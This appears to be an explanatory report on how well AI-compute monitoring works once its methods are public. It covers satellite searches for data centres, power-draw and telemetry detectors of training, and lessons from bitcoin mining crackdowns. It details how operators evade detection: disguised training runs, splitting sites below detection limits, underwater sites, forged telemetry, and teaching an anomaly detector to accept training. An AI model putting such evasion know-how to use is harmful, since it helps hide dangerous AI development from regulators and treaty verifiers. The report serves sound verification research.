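# How well AI-compute monitoring works once its methods are public

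## What do compute monitors watch, and what changes when their methods are public?

Compute monitoring means tracking the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it needs. Large AI systems run on specialised chips, often tens of thousands at once. Only a few companies can make these chips, which use a great deal of electricity and give off a matching amount of heat. Many of them are housed in buildings large enough to see in satellite images. Governments, drafters of treaties and independent researchers hope to use this evidence to learn who is building powerful AI, where, and on what scale. Most of the methods they propose are in published papers, which the people being monitored can also read. A method may work much less well on a company that has studied it than on one that has never thought about it.

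The monitor is whoever watches the hardware, whether a regulator, a treaty body, an intelligence agency, a manufacturer or an outside researcher. The operator is whoever runs the chips. A signal is anything observable that varies with the number, location, ownership or use of those chips. An informed evader is an operator who knows the monitor's method and tries to hide from it.

### Chips, data centres, training and inference

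An AI chip, or accelerator, does many simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A data centre is a building that houses the chips and their power supply, network and cooling. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, and the building has to remove about the same amount of heat.

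An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training builds or changes a model by adjusting its weights. The chips pass data forward through the weights, measure the error in the result, and work backwards to find how each weight should change. Inference runs a finished model to answer a request and needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

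Training and inference also differ in the rhythm of their power draw. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then pause together to exchange corrections to the model, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because the serving software keeps adding requests to the batch and dropping finished ones. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that uses this difference.

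Regulators usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 United States executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

### Who wants to watch, and why

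Regulators are drawn to compute because it is much easier to control than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons: training runs need detectable physical infrastructure, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted.

Export control is the most developed use of compute monitoring. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and by 2025 its controls reached more than a dozen countries, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The controls take effect at the sale, but they presuppose that someone can tell afterwards where a chip went and who uses it. Ansari notes that the controls provide no way to do this. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial benefit, since the United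 States might be able to replace some blanket bans with permission for harmless uses if sellers could verify how their exported chips were used.

A more ambitious use of monitoring is to verify a treaty. States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the example of the United States and China checking on each other, and assumes that the government trying to cheat has ample money and skill. Such a government would be much harder to catch than a company avoiding a reporting requirement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six use satellites, five monitor power consumption, four rely on verification functions in the chip, and two require computing providers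 to verify their customers' identities.

Monitors also scrutinise the companies that build the most powerful models. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders have begun to gather their own evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to catalogue data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

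Baker and colleagues favour monitoring but warn that careless verification could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of the verifiers. Monitors therefore have reason to prefer signals that reveal little beyond the fact they are checking, and these signals are often indirect.

### Five kinds of signal

Compute monitors check that operators use declared compute as stated, and they search for undeclared compute. Compute is declared if the monitor knows that the chips exist and where they are.

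Power draw helps with both tasks. The total gives an idea of how many chips a building holds, and how it varies from second to second may show whether the chips are training a model. Cooling helps mainly with the search, because a 10-megawatt data centre needs large chiller plants or cooling towers, which look odd on a building of its size.

Supply-chain records track chips from the factory through sale and shipping to installation. They are practical because the industry depends on a few suppliers. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

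Cloud customer data cover the many developers who rent chips. Providers already log chip-hours and hardware types for billing, and know-your-customer checks would also require them to identify their customers and those customers' owners.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report or limit where or how someone uses the chip. Some would pass on telemetry, the chip's readings of its own power, temperature and utilisation. Others would produce an attestation, a statement about the device's identity or state, signed with a secret key inside the device.

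### Kerckhoffs, Shannon and the use of a key

Cryptographers have a rule that a system should stay secure even after the opponent learns how it works. The rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs's essay on ciphers for the French army, which sets six requirements for a military cipher. The second and most famous is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The other four are that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use.

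His reasons were practical. Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, dictionaries and devices that make up a system, not the key. When many officers carry the same codebook, the enemy can capture a copy in any skirmish. He tells of a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Napoleon's marshal Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the ministry to accept only methods that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

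Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made this a mathematical assumption: "the enemy knows the system being used". He called it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since opponents eventually find out how a system works. In his theory, a secrecy system is a family of scrambling operations, one for each possible key. The enemy knows the family but not which member is in use. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A system with only one possible key gives no secrecy, because anyone who knows the method can undo it.

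The modern textbook form of Kerckhoffs' principle is that a system's security must depend entirely on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge (Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding a design can still slow an attacker down and objects only to relying on it.

A key helps because it is small, secret and replaceable. A few people or a sealed component can guard a short number far more easily than a whole organisation can guard a method that hundreds of engineers helped to design. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it and the system is as secure as before. According to *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the introduction to an English reprint of the essay, people often forget that Kerckhoffs's list includes the ability to replace the key. Without that ability, there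 is much less to gain from making the method public.

Some monitoring has a key in this sense. In Scher and Thiergart's account of location checks, a chip proves where it is by answering timed messages and signing its replies with a private key. The procedure can be public, but someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be elsewhere. A random choice of which data centre to inspect next week is also a key, because the operator may know the odds without knowing which centre will be chosen. Shannon allowed the key to include the choice of method, so a monitor who picks unpredictably among several tests gains something even if all of the tests are public.

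### A cooling tower has no key

Most of the signals have nothing like a cryptographic key that the monitor can replace when it needs to. Suppose a monitor announces that it finds secret data centres by looking for large cooling equipment on small buildings. Anyone planning a secret data centre now knows what to avoid. The method relied on a pattern in how people build data centres, and that pattern may disappear permanently once builders have a reason to depart from it.

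Shannon's theory, which made Kerckhoffs's rule precise, was never meant to cover hidden data centres. It deals with ciphers, where the enemy can see that a message exists but cannot read it. Shannon separated these from "concealment systems" such as invisible ink, which hide the existence of the message, and he set concealment aside as mainly a psychological problem. A hidden data centre is a concealment problem because the operator is trying to keep the monitor from finding out that it exists.

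However, publishing a monitoring method does not always defeat it. An operator who knows that monitors look for heat still has to get rid of 10 megawatts of heat. For signals without a key, knowing the method helps an operator only as far as the physics and economics of AI allow them to change the signal.

### Three degrees of knowledge

Operators can know a monitoring method in very different amounts of detail. At a minimum, the operator knows that someone watches a given signal, such as electricity use. This is enough to prompt some caution, but not to show how much is needed. An operator who doesn't know at what point the signal looks suspicious may disguise too little and get caught, or disguise too much and waste money.

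An operator may instead know the full procedure, including the thresholds. In their tests, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its settings, its alarm threshold and the power meter's specification. The only unknown is the random noise in the meter's readings. This noise works a little like a key because it is new each time and the operator cannot predict it, but it matters only for cases close to the threshold.

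An operator is most dangerous when it has the detector itself, because it can then test a disguise in private and adjust it until the alarm stays off. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in the last of five rounds between a team improving a detector and a team evading it. The detector was a classifier, a program that had learned from examples to tell training from other work by the chips' telemetry. With access to its internals, the evaders escaped up to 94% of the time. The defenders then retrained the classifier on those disguises. It recognised all of them, but caught only 43–87% of disguises of the same kind that had been left out of the retraining. Rahman and Tajdari compare the situation to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier, and call it a disaster scenario.

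How much publishing a monitoring procedure reveals about the detector depends on the type of detector. An engineer can rebuild a formula from a paper that gives its settings. A classifier trained on private data is harder to rebuild from a description. If human analysts weigh several kinds of evidence, there may be no detector that an operator could steal and practice evading. So anyone who claims that a method "survives disclosure" needs to specify what the monitor disclosed.

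### Two measures of robustness

A signal is robust if it still detects evaders who know how it works, with a tolerable false-alarm rate, or if it makes evasion very expensive. A signal can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

The detection rate is the share of real violations that a method catches. It means little by itself, because a method that flags everyone catches every violation. It has to be reported with a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent cases that the method flags. Kimpson and colleagues allow false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. A day has 288 of these, so an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. They therefore use a limit of 0.1% when judging a whole day. False alarms also add up across sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt.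 If a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would be sent to 100 to 300 innocent sites.

The cost of evasion is the disadvantage an operator accepts to hide a run: extra chips, slower training, a worse model or delay. To see how this cost combines with the detection rate, suppose a forbidden training run costs $100 million and a detector catches 95% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After the monitor publishes its method, operators learn to disguise their runs, which lowers the detection rate to 60% but doubles the cost of a run. Assume that an operator who is caught loses the money spent on the run but suffers no other penalty.

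| Operator's choice | Cost of one run | Runs that escape | Spending per undetected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | $100 million | 5% | $2,000 million |
| A disguise that costs nothing | $100 million | 40% | $250 million |
| A disguise that doubles the cost | $200 million | 40% | $500 million |

Publishing the monitor's methods cut the average cost of an undetected run from $2 billion to $500 million. Half of that $500 million comes from the expense of disguising the run. If disguise were free, the monitor would have to raise its detection rate from 60% to 80% to bring the average cost back up to $500 million.

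The extra computing a disguise requires can be enough to stop some operators, even if the detection rate is zero. Suppose a run needs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and the operator has managed to hide exactly 10,000 chips and must finish in that time. If the disguise doubles the computing required, the run needs 20,000 chips or 200 days, so this operator cannot do it. An operator who tries to get the extra chips has to buy, power and cool them, which makes the operation more visible in every other signal. The overhead may also last longer than the detection rate, which describes one detector against the disguises people have tried so far. A better disguise could lower the detection rate next month, but it may not remove the overhead if that comes from the way training works.

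The argument depends on how much the operator can afford. A government that thinks a model will decide a war will readily pay double, so in that case the detection rate matters more than the added expense.

The doubling is plausible. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, though at least 87% of such runs were still detected over a full day. In small training experiments, disguised runs needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same model quality. Nobody has yet measured how much extra computing a disguise would require for a run of the size that treaties are meant to address.

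### What to ask of every signal

Some signals are unavoidable results of computing, while others depend on how the operator works. Computing always produces heat, but a cooling tower is only one way to remove it. Power draw includes both kinds of signal. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move the energy of the backward pass around but cannot train without using it. The once-a-second beat is less certain to appear, because it comes from chips working in step, which is an engineering convention. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training that abandons this convention. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) more cautiously asks how much hidden computation a given power reading could allow at most, whatever the type of work. Shipping records are even less closely tied to computing, since chips can run without them.

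How hard it is to suppress the signal or fake an innocent one depends heavily on who controls the instrument. A meter that the monitor owns and seals on the incoming cable measures real current, so the operator can change the reading only by changing what the chips or the power equipment do. Telemetry, by contrast, is reported by the operator's own machine. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results hold only if some protected hardware stops the operator from forging those numbers.

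A monitor also has to know which part of its method can stay secret, and whether that part could be replaced after a leak. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on through all the accidents of a long campaign. A monitor can easily change next week's inspection list, but replacing secrets inside chips already in a rival's data centre would be a major undertaking.

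Finally, the operator may adapt faster than the monitor. In Rahman and Tajdari's contest, each new set of disguises had some success until the defenders had seen examples and retrained. A real monitor would be similarly vulnerable after each new disguise appeared. Two other detectors reduce this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) trained a detector on some disguises and tested it on others. For three of four unfamiliar disguises, it still recognised AI training at least 99% of the time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector that needs no examples of cheating, because it learns only what permitted work looks like in the current a chip draws and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of forbidden training, including training under five disguises.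 However, an operator who trains a model while the monitor is recording permitted work can teach this detector to accept training, and no alarm will reveal it.

Software on both sides can change within days, but hardware takes much longer. Ansari cites estimates that full governance functions in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. An operator who found a flaw in the design on the first day could keep exploiting it for much of that time.

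## Can a data centre stay hidden when its builders know what observers look for?

### How outsiders find a data centre

Epoch AI has published the procedure behind its catalogue of data centres, so anyone planning a secret site can read what searchers look for. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a search usually starts with company announcements, local news, other databases and social media posts. These often narrow the location to a town or county, and an analyst then searches satellite images of the area. In one case, analysts read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the site because its buildings matched those at an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

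From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, except that it has fan-topped cooling units on its roof or around it, a row of backup diesel generators beside it, and a nearby substation that connects it to the grid. Analysts can also estimate the site's power capacity from the cooling units. They count the fans, measure their diameter and calculate how much heat the units can remove, which is roughly the power that the chips can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They expect about 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

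Permits and company documents give details that the images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American builders normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Thermal infrared cameras add evidence that the equipment is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images, published a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company was demonstrating its product on one of the largest mines in the country rather than searching for an unknown site.

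Electricity companies can also provide evidence, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, cold stores and telephone exchanges do the same, so a flat load only makes a site a candidate. The monitor also needs the utility's cooperation, and can't use this method to find a site that generates its own power.

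Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is impressive for a small group working mostly from public sources, but it reflects how well the group finds sites whose owners file permits and talk to journalists. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 megawatts, which the group has given less attention. Amazon's standard data centre building is a more worrying gap. It can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside, so a large site can lack the most telling feature even when nobody is trying to hide it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

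### What stands out at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how a data centre leaves less evidence as it gets smaller, assuming at first that nobody is hiding it. Their argument depends on cooling towers, which make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of tall towers next to a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore suspicious. Smaller sites use equipment that doesn't stand out.

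| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Where the same cooling is common | Who else draws a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, chip factories and large bitcoin mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
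| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

The data-centre counts come from *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) and are probably too low, because its data omit company-owned and Chinese sites.

The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single test of a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. They do not say how many large sites were in the sample, so the true miss rate for large sites is uncertain. If there were 20, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that rate would be 14%, and if there were 100, it would be 3%. They also do not report how often the classifier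 mistook other buildings for data centres. They acknowledge that a single study can show that detection is possible at this size, but cannot show that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this classifier.

None of this accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if builders actively hide their sites, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. This conclusion is a judgement rather than a test result, and they call it very uncertain. They set their upper limit on the largest hidden cluster by counting chips that nobody can trace to an owner, not by searching for buildings.

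### Ten thousand false alarms

Small sites are hard to find partly because so many buildings resemble them. Suppose a monitor screens a million buildings, 20 of which contain hidden AI chips. Its detector catches 90% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent buildings. That produces 18 real sites and about 10,000 false alarms, so inspectors will visit more than 550 innocent buildings for every hidden site they find. A million candidates is realistic for sites the size of a container, given how many American businesses draw as much power.

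Suppose the builders read the method and make their sites look more ordinary, so that the detection rate falls to 45%. The list then has 9 real sites and the same 10,000 false alarms. The monitor could make the detector more sensitive, but if this raises the false-alarm rate to 3%, the list grows to 30,000 buildings.

False alarms are much easier to check when monitoring is limited to large sites. If 10,000 data centres, factories and mines worldwide draw at least 10 megawatts, inspectors could visit all 100 (1%) that are wrongly flagged. Baker and colleagues think satellite and infrared images are especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Inspections are realistic only when there are few suspects. Comparing the images with electricity records could shorten the list further, provided that the same disguise does not work against both.

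### Heat has to leave the building

An operator who knows the method cannot avoid producing heat, but can move it, spread it out or mix it with someone else's. Publishing the method therefore weakens monitoring most for sites just above the detection limit. An operator planning a 12-megawatt site, just over the published limit, could split it into two sites that both fall below it. An operator who needs 100 megawatts would have to split it more than ten ways and keep every part secret. An operator with a single megawatt gains almost nothing from the publication, since nobody was likely to spot the site anyway.

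*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) illustrates what splitting involves with a secret training run of 10²⁷ FLOP that has to finish in about two years. The run needs roughly 20,000 H100s operating continuously and draws 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 homes. In one building, the chips would be well above the satellite limit. Groups of 2,048 chips would need about ten sites of around 3 megawatts each, all below the limit, and groups of 16 would need more than 1,200 sites. Every additional site needs a building, a power supply and people who know about it. Baker and colleagues expect that a very decentralised network would involve many accomplices, so interviews and whistleblowers might still expose it.

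An operator might instead put all the chips inside a large factory. The same study maps American industrial sites that use at least 150 megawatts on average, about five times what the 20,000 chips would draw, and treats them as possible hosts. If the monitor chooses at random which factories to inspect, the operator can't predict which ones to avoid. Suppose there are 200 such factories and inspectors visit 20. If all the chips are in one factory, the chance of finding them is 10%. If the operator has divided them among ten factories, the chance of finding at least one group is about two in three. Splitting the chips makes them harder to detect by satellite but easier to find through random inspections. However, the operator could also hide smaller groups in smaller factories, which would lengthen the list inspectors have to choose from.

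Even 200 megawatts of heat from an underwater data centre may be undetectable by satellite if enough moving water absorbs it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. They calculate that a current of only 0.17 metres per second, slower than most coastal water, would limit surface warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, the surface would warm by about 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer.

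An underwater site would create other problems for its operator. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Monitors can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure hulls. Repairs would also be a constant problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Common repairs include unplugging a network part and plugging it back in, which is hard to do on the seabed. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. Those alternatives may be easier to find once they are running, but their builders can use ordinary contractors and deliveries.

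### Builders adapt more slowly than analysts

The builder of a secret data centre has to choose a disguise that will still work against whatever analysts learn over the following years. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took between 1 and 3.6 years of construction to reach one gigawatt. A secret site of 10 or 30 megawatts would be a smaller job, but its builder would still have to choose the cooling and power supply early, and changing either later would mean rebuilding. Image analysts who learn of a new disguise can look for it in old images as well as new ones. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images sharp enough to show when land was cleared.

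The analyst's advantage depends on discovering the disguise. Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power draw of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because the result was absurd for a building of that size, and they corrected their method. They would get no such warning from a secret site that passed for a cold store, and might go on missing every site of the same design until an inspector or a whistleblower exposed one. If that took longer than two years, the training run in the example above would already be over.

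Old images can show that a building went up, but not what its owner later put inside. Teague and colleagues note a similar problem with undersea cables, which would not look suspicious if an operator laid them before a treaty took effect or as part of a normal commercial project.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

No government has yet searched its territory for secret AI data centres, but several have searched for secret bitcoin mines. Mining computers compete for new coins by making enormous numbers of guesses. They run day and night, so they produce the same steady power draw and heat as AI chips. China once had as much as 75% of the world's mining, which used about 5 gigawatts according to Pilz and Heim. When the government banned mining in 2021, the miners knew that their electricity use would give them away.

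In June 2021 the authorities in Sichuan reportedly ordered power companies to cut off every cryptocurrency mine within days, and told local governments to carry out a "dragnet-style investigation" (Hong Kong Free Press, *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining*, 2021). A former miner described officials coming to check that the machines were gone.

*New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that China's share of global bitcoin mining was already falling before the June 2021 crackdown. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the share then dropped to practically zero in July and August, but jumped back to 22.29% (30.47 EH/s) in September. In January 2022 it was still 21.11%, second only to the United States.

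These figures show where miners appeared to be. The Cambridge researchers could not observe the machines, so they relied on mining pools, which combine the work of many miners, for data on where each miner connected from. A miner can disguise that location with a virtual private network, which routes the connection through another place. The researchers doubted that anyone could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept running all summer behind foreign connections, then switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The data also put 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. The zero recorded for China just after the ban, when an accurate measurement would have been most useful, was almost certainly wrong, and nobody knows by how much.

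The Cambridge researchers say underground miners hid mainly by using off-grid electricity and running small, scattered sites. This fits Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. Operators who knew what the authorities were looking for switched to unmetered power and to sites too small to stand out.

Chinese mining was still substantial four years later. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) reports that the mining company Luxor estimated it at 145 EH/s, or 14.05% of the world total. The data firm CryptoQuant put the share at 15% to 20%, according to LexisNexis (2025). Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) equates 100 EH/s with about 1.3 gigawatts. At that rate, 145 EH/s would draw about 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power almost two million H100-equivalents.

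Even a crackdown on bitcoin mining in Xinjiang did not establish how much mining capacity was there. In December 2025 an industry executive claimed that the authorities had shut down at least 400,000 machines, with about 100 EH/s of capacity. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) used data from the whole bitcoin network to lower the estimate to about 20 EH/s. If the lower estimate is right, the crackdown removed about a seventh of the capacity that Luxor had estimated for China.

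Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 mining rigs in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid. If each drew around 3 kilowatts, as the Xinjiang figures suggest, the machines seized in a typical raid drew about 80 kilowatts, less than 100 H100-equivalents would. So governments can find sites of this size in large numbers. However, the Malaysian miners were bypassing their meters to steal electricity, so the power company had its own reasons to look for the losses. An operator who paid for the electricity would not have left this clue. The energy ministry also counted about 14,000 illegal sites over five years, several times the number of raids.

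The comparison with AI is imperfect. China's miners may have survived partly because local officials stopped looking. A Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025) attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a data centre boom in energy-rich provinces. A government that felt threatened by secret AI projects would probably try harder to find them. Mining is also easier to scatter, because each machine can work alone, whereas chips training a model have to exchange corrections constantly. Scher and Thiergart expect this difference to shrink as developers learn to train models across many sites. They suggest that several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Each group would draw about 5 megawatts, below the size at which Clymer's classifier found every site.

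In another respect, the miners were easier to watch than a secret AI project would be. They earned money only by submitting their work to a public network, so everyone could see the worldwide total of mining and only its location was in doubt. An AI developer does not have to submit anything, so no public total would alert a monitor that it had missed a secret cluster. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both chips and data centres, but expect tracking the chips to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

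## Does power draw still reveal AI training when the operator knows the detector?

A monitor that has located a data centre still has to find out what the chips are doing. An agreement might let an operator run finished models but forbid training new ones. Both activities use the same chips in the same building, so a satellite image can't show which one is happening. The pattern of the power draw might show it, and three studies from 2026 tested this against operators who disguise their training.

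### Why training has a rhythm

The once-a-second rhythm of training comes from the pauses in which the chips exchange corrections. The chips pause together because none can start the next round until the slowest has finished. In the power model Kimpson and colleagues use, the working phase takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange.

The rhythm is strong because the chips' power draw rises and falls together. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts in step, the building's draw swings by 1 megawatt. If they swing independently, most of the changes cancel out and the typical swing is about 10 kilowatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of chips. A chip training alone has hardly any rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues measured a ripple of about 0.4% of power draw on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip.

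Inference usually lacks this rhythm because its batches keep changing and separate servers don't wait for each other, so the fluctuations in power draw spread over many frequencies. But an operator who runs a finished model over a large set of documents may repeat the same synchronised work for hours, which can look like training.

Some training repeats much more slowly than once a second. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a power trace, measured on a training chip, that repeats roughly every 20 seconds. A detector that searches only for faster rhythms might miss such a run even if nobody tried to hide it.

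### Three places to measure

A monitor can measure power draw by reading the chip's own telemetry, clamping a probe around the chip's power cable, or metering the whole building's supply.

| | Chip telemetry | Probe on a chip's cable | Meter for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Current flowing into one chip | Total power draw |
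| Readings per second in the 2026 studies | 1 | 10 million | 20, though 2 were enough |
| Who controls the instrument | Whoever runs the machine | The monitor | The monitor |
| What the operator can still change | The work and, without protected hardware, the readings | The work | The work, and any power equipment between the chips and the meter |
| Equipment for 10,000 chips | None | 10,000 probes | One meter, or a few |

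Telemetry is the cheapest option and is reasonably trustworthy if the suspect is a cloud customer, because the cloud provider controls the machine. A company that owns its chips could forge the readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work. The probe and the building meter avoid this problem, but the monitor has to install them, guard them against tampering and get permission to enter the site.

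### What the chip reports

Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which they had tried to disguise. The disguises from all five rounds of the contest fell into 20 families.

The headline figure of 98.2% is the share of 30-second stretches that the classifier correctly labelled as training or something else. No run was used both to train and to test the classifier, but it had usually learned from other runs of the same program or the same disguise. So 98.2% measures how well it recognises behaviour it already knows. The false-alarm rate in this test was 3.06%. If the errors fell evenly across chips, the classifier would flag about 300 chips at any moment at an innocent site with 10,000. A monitor would need to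 see many chips flagged, or the same ones flagged for a long time, before acting.

To find out how the classifier copes with new tricks, Rahman and Tajdari retrained it 20 times, leaving out one family of disguises each time and testing on the missing family. Average detection was 92.2%. (Gargiulo, comparing the two studies, mistakenly gives 98.2% as the result of this test.)

The 43–87% figure comes from the same test but covers only two of the 20 families. The evaders designed these two with access to the previous classifier, the most dangerous case for a monitor. Detection averaged 87% for the family that trained the whole model and 43% for the one that adjusted only a small part of it. These averages are not limits on what an evader could achieve. A much simpler disguise from the first round, whose designers had no access to the classifier, reduced detection to 59%.

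Larger jobs were harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari tried four disguises that spread training over several chips, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of each, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. Chips that train together have to exchange data, which leaves further traces in the telemetry. But the largest machine in the study had only eight chips, and a treaty would cover runs on thousands.

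They also connected one desktop computer to a wall meter. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, so the machine drew 180–230 watts more than the AI chip's telemetry showed, compared with 68–80 watts more during ordinary AI work. A wall meter may therefore expose an operator who has disguised the chip's readings.

### What a probe on the cable adds

Gargiulo clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. They covered training and inference for each of 17 AI models, and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. The detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, so accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo cut the sampling rate from 10 million to 38,000 readings per second.

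Training is easiest to recognise when the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't have. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, so the current dips briefly. A meter that takes one reading a second would blur the dip. The probe's ability to detect it may explain why five seconds of data were enough.

Gargiulo then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, 170 of each. Three of the disguises hardly ever fooled a detector that had not seen them before. The fourth again involved adjusting a small part of a model between long stretches of inference, and the detector caught it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the AI model.

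Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip raised detection of the fourth disguise to 98–100%. But Gargiulo designed the rule for this disguise, so the improvement does not show that the probe would do as well against a new one.

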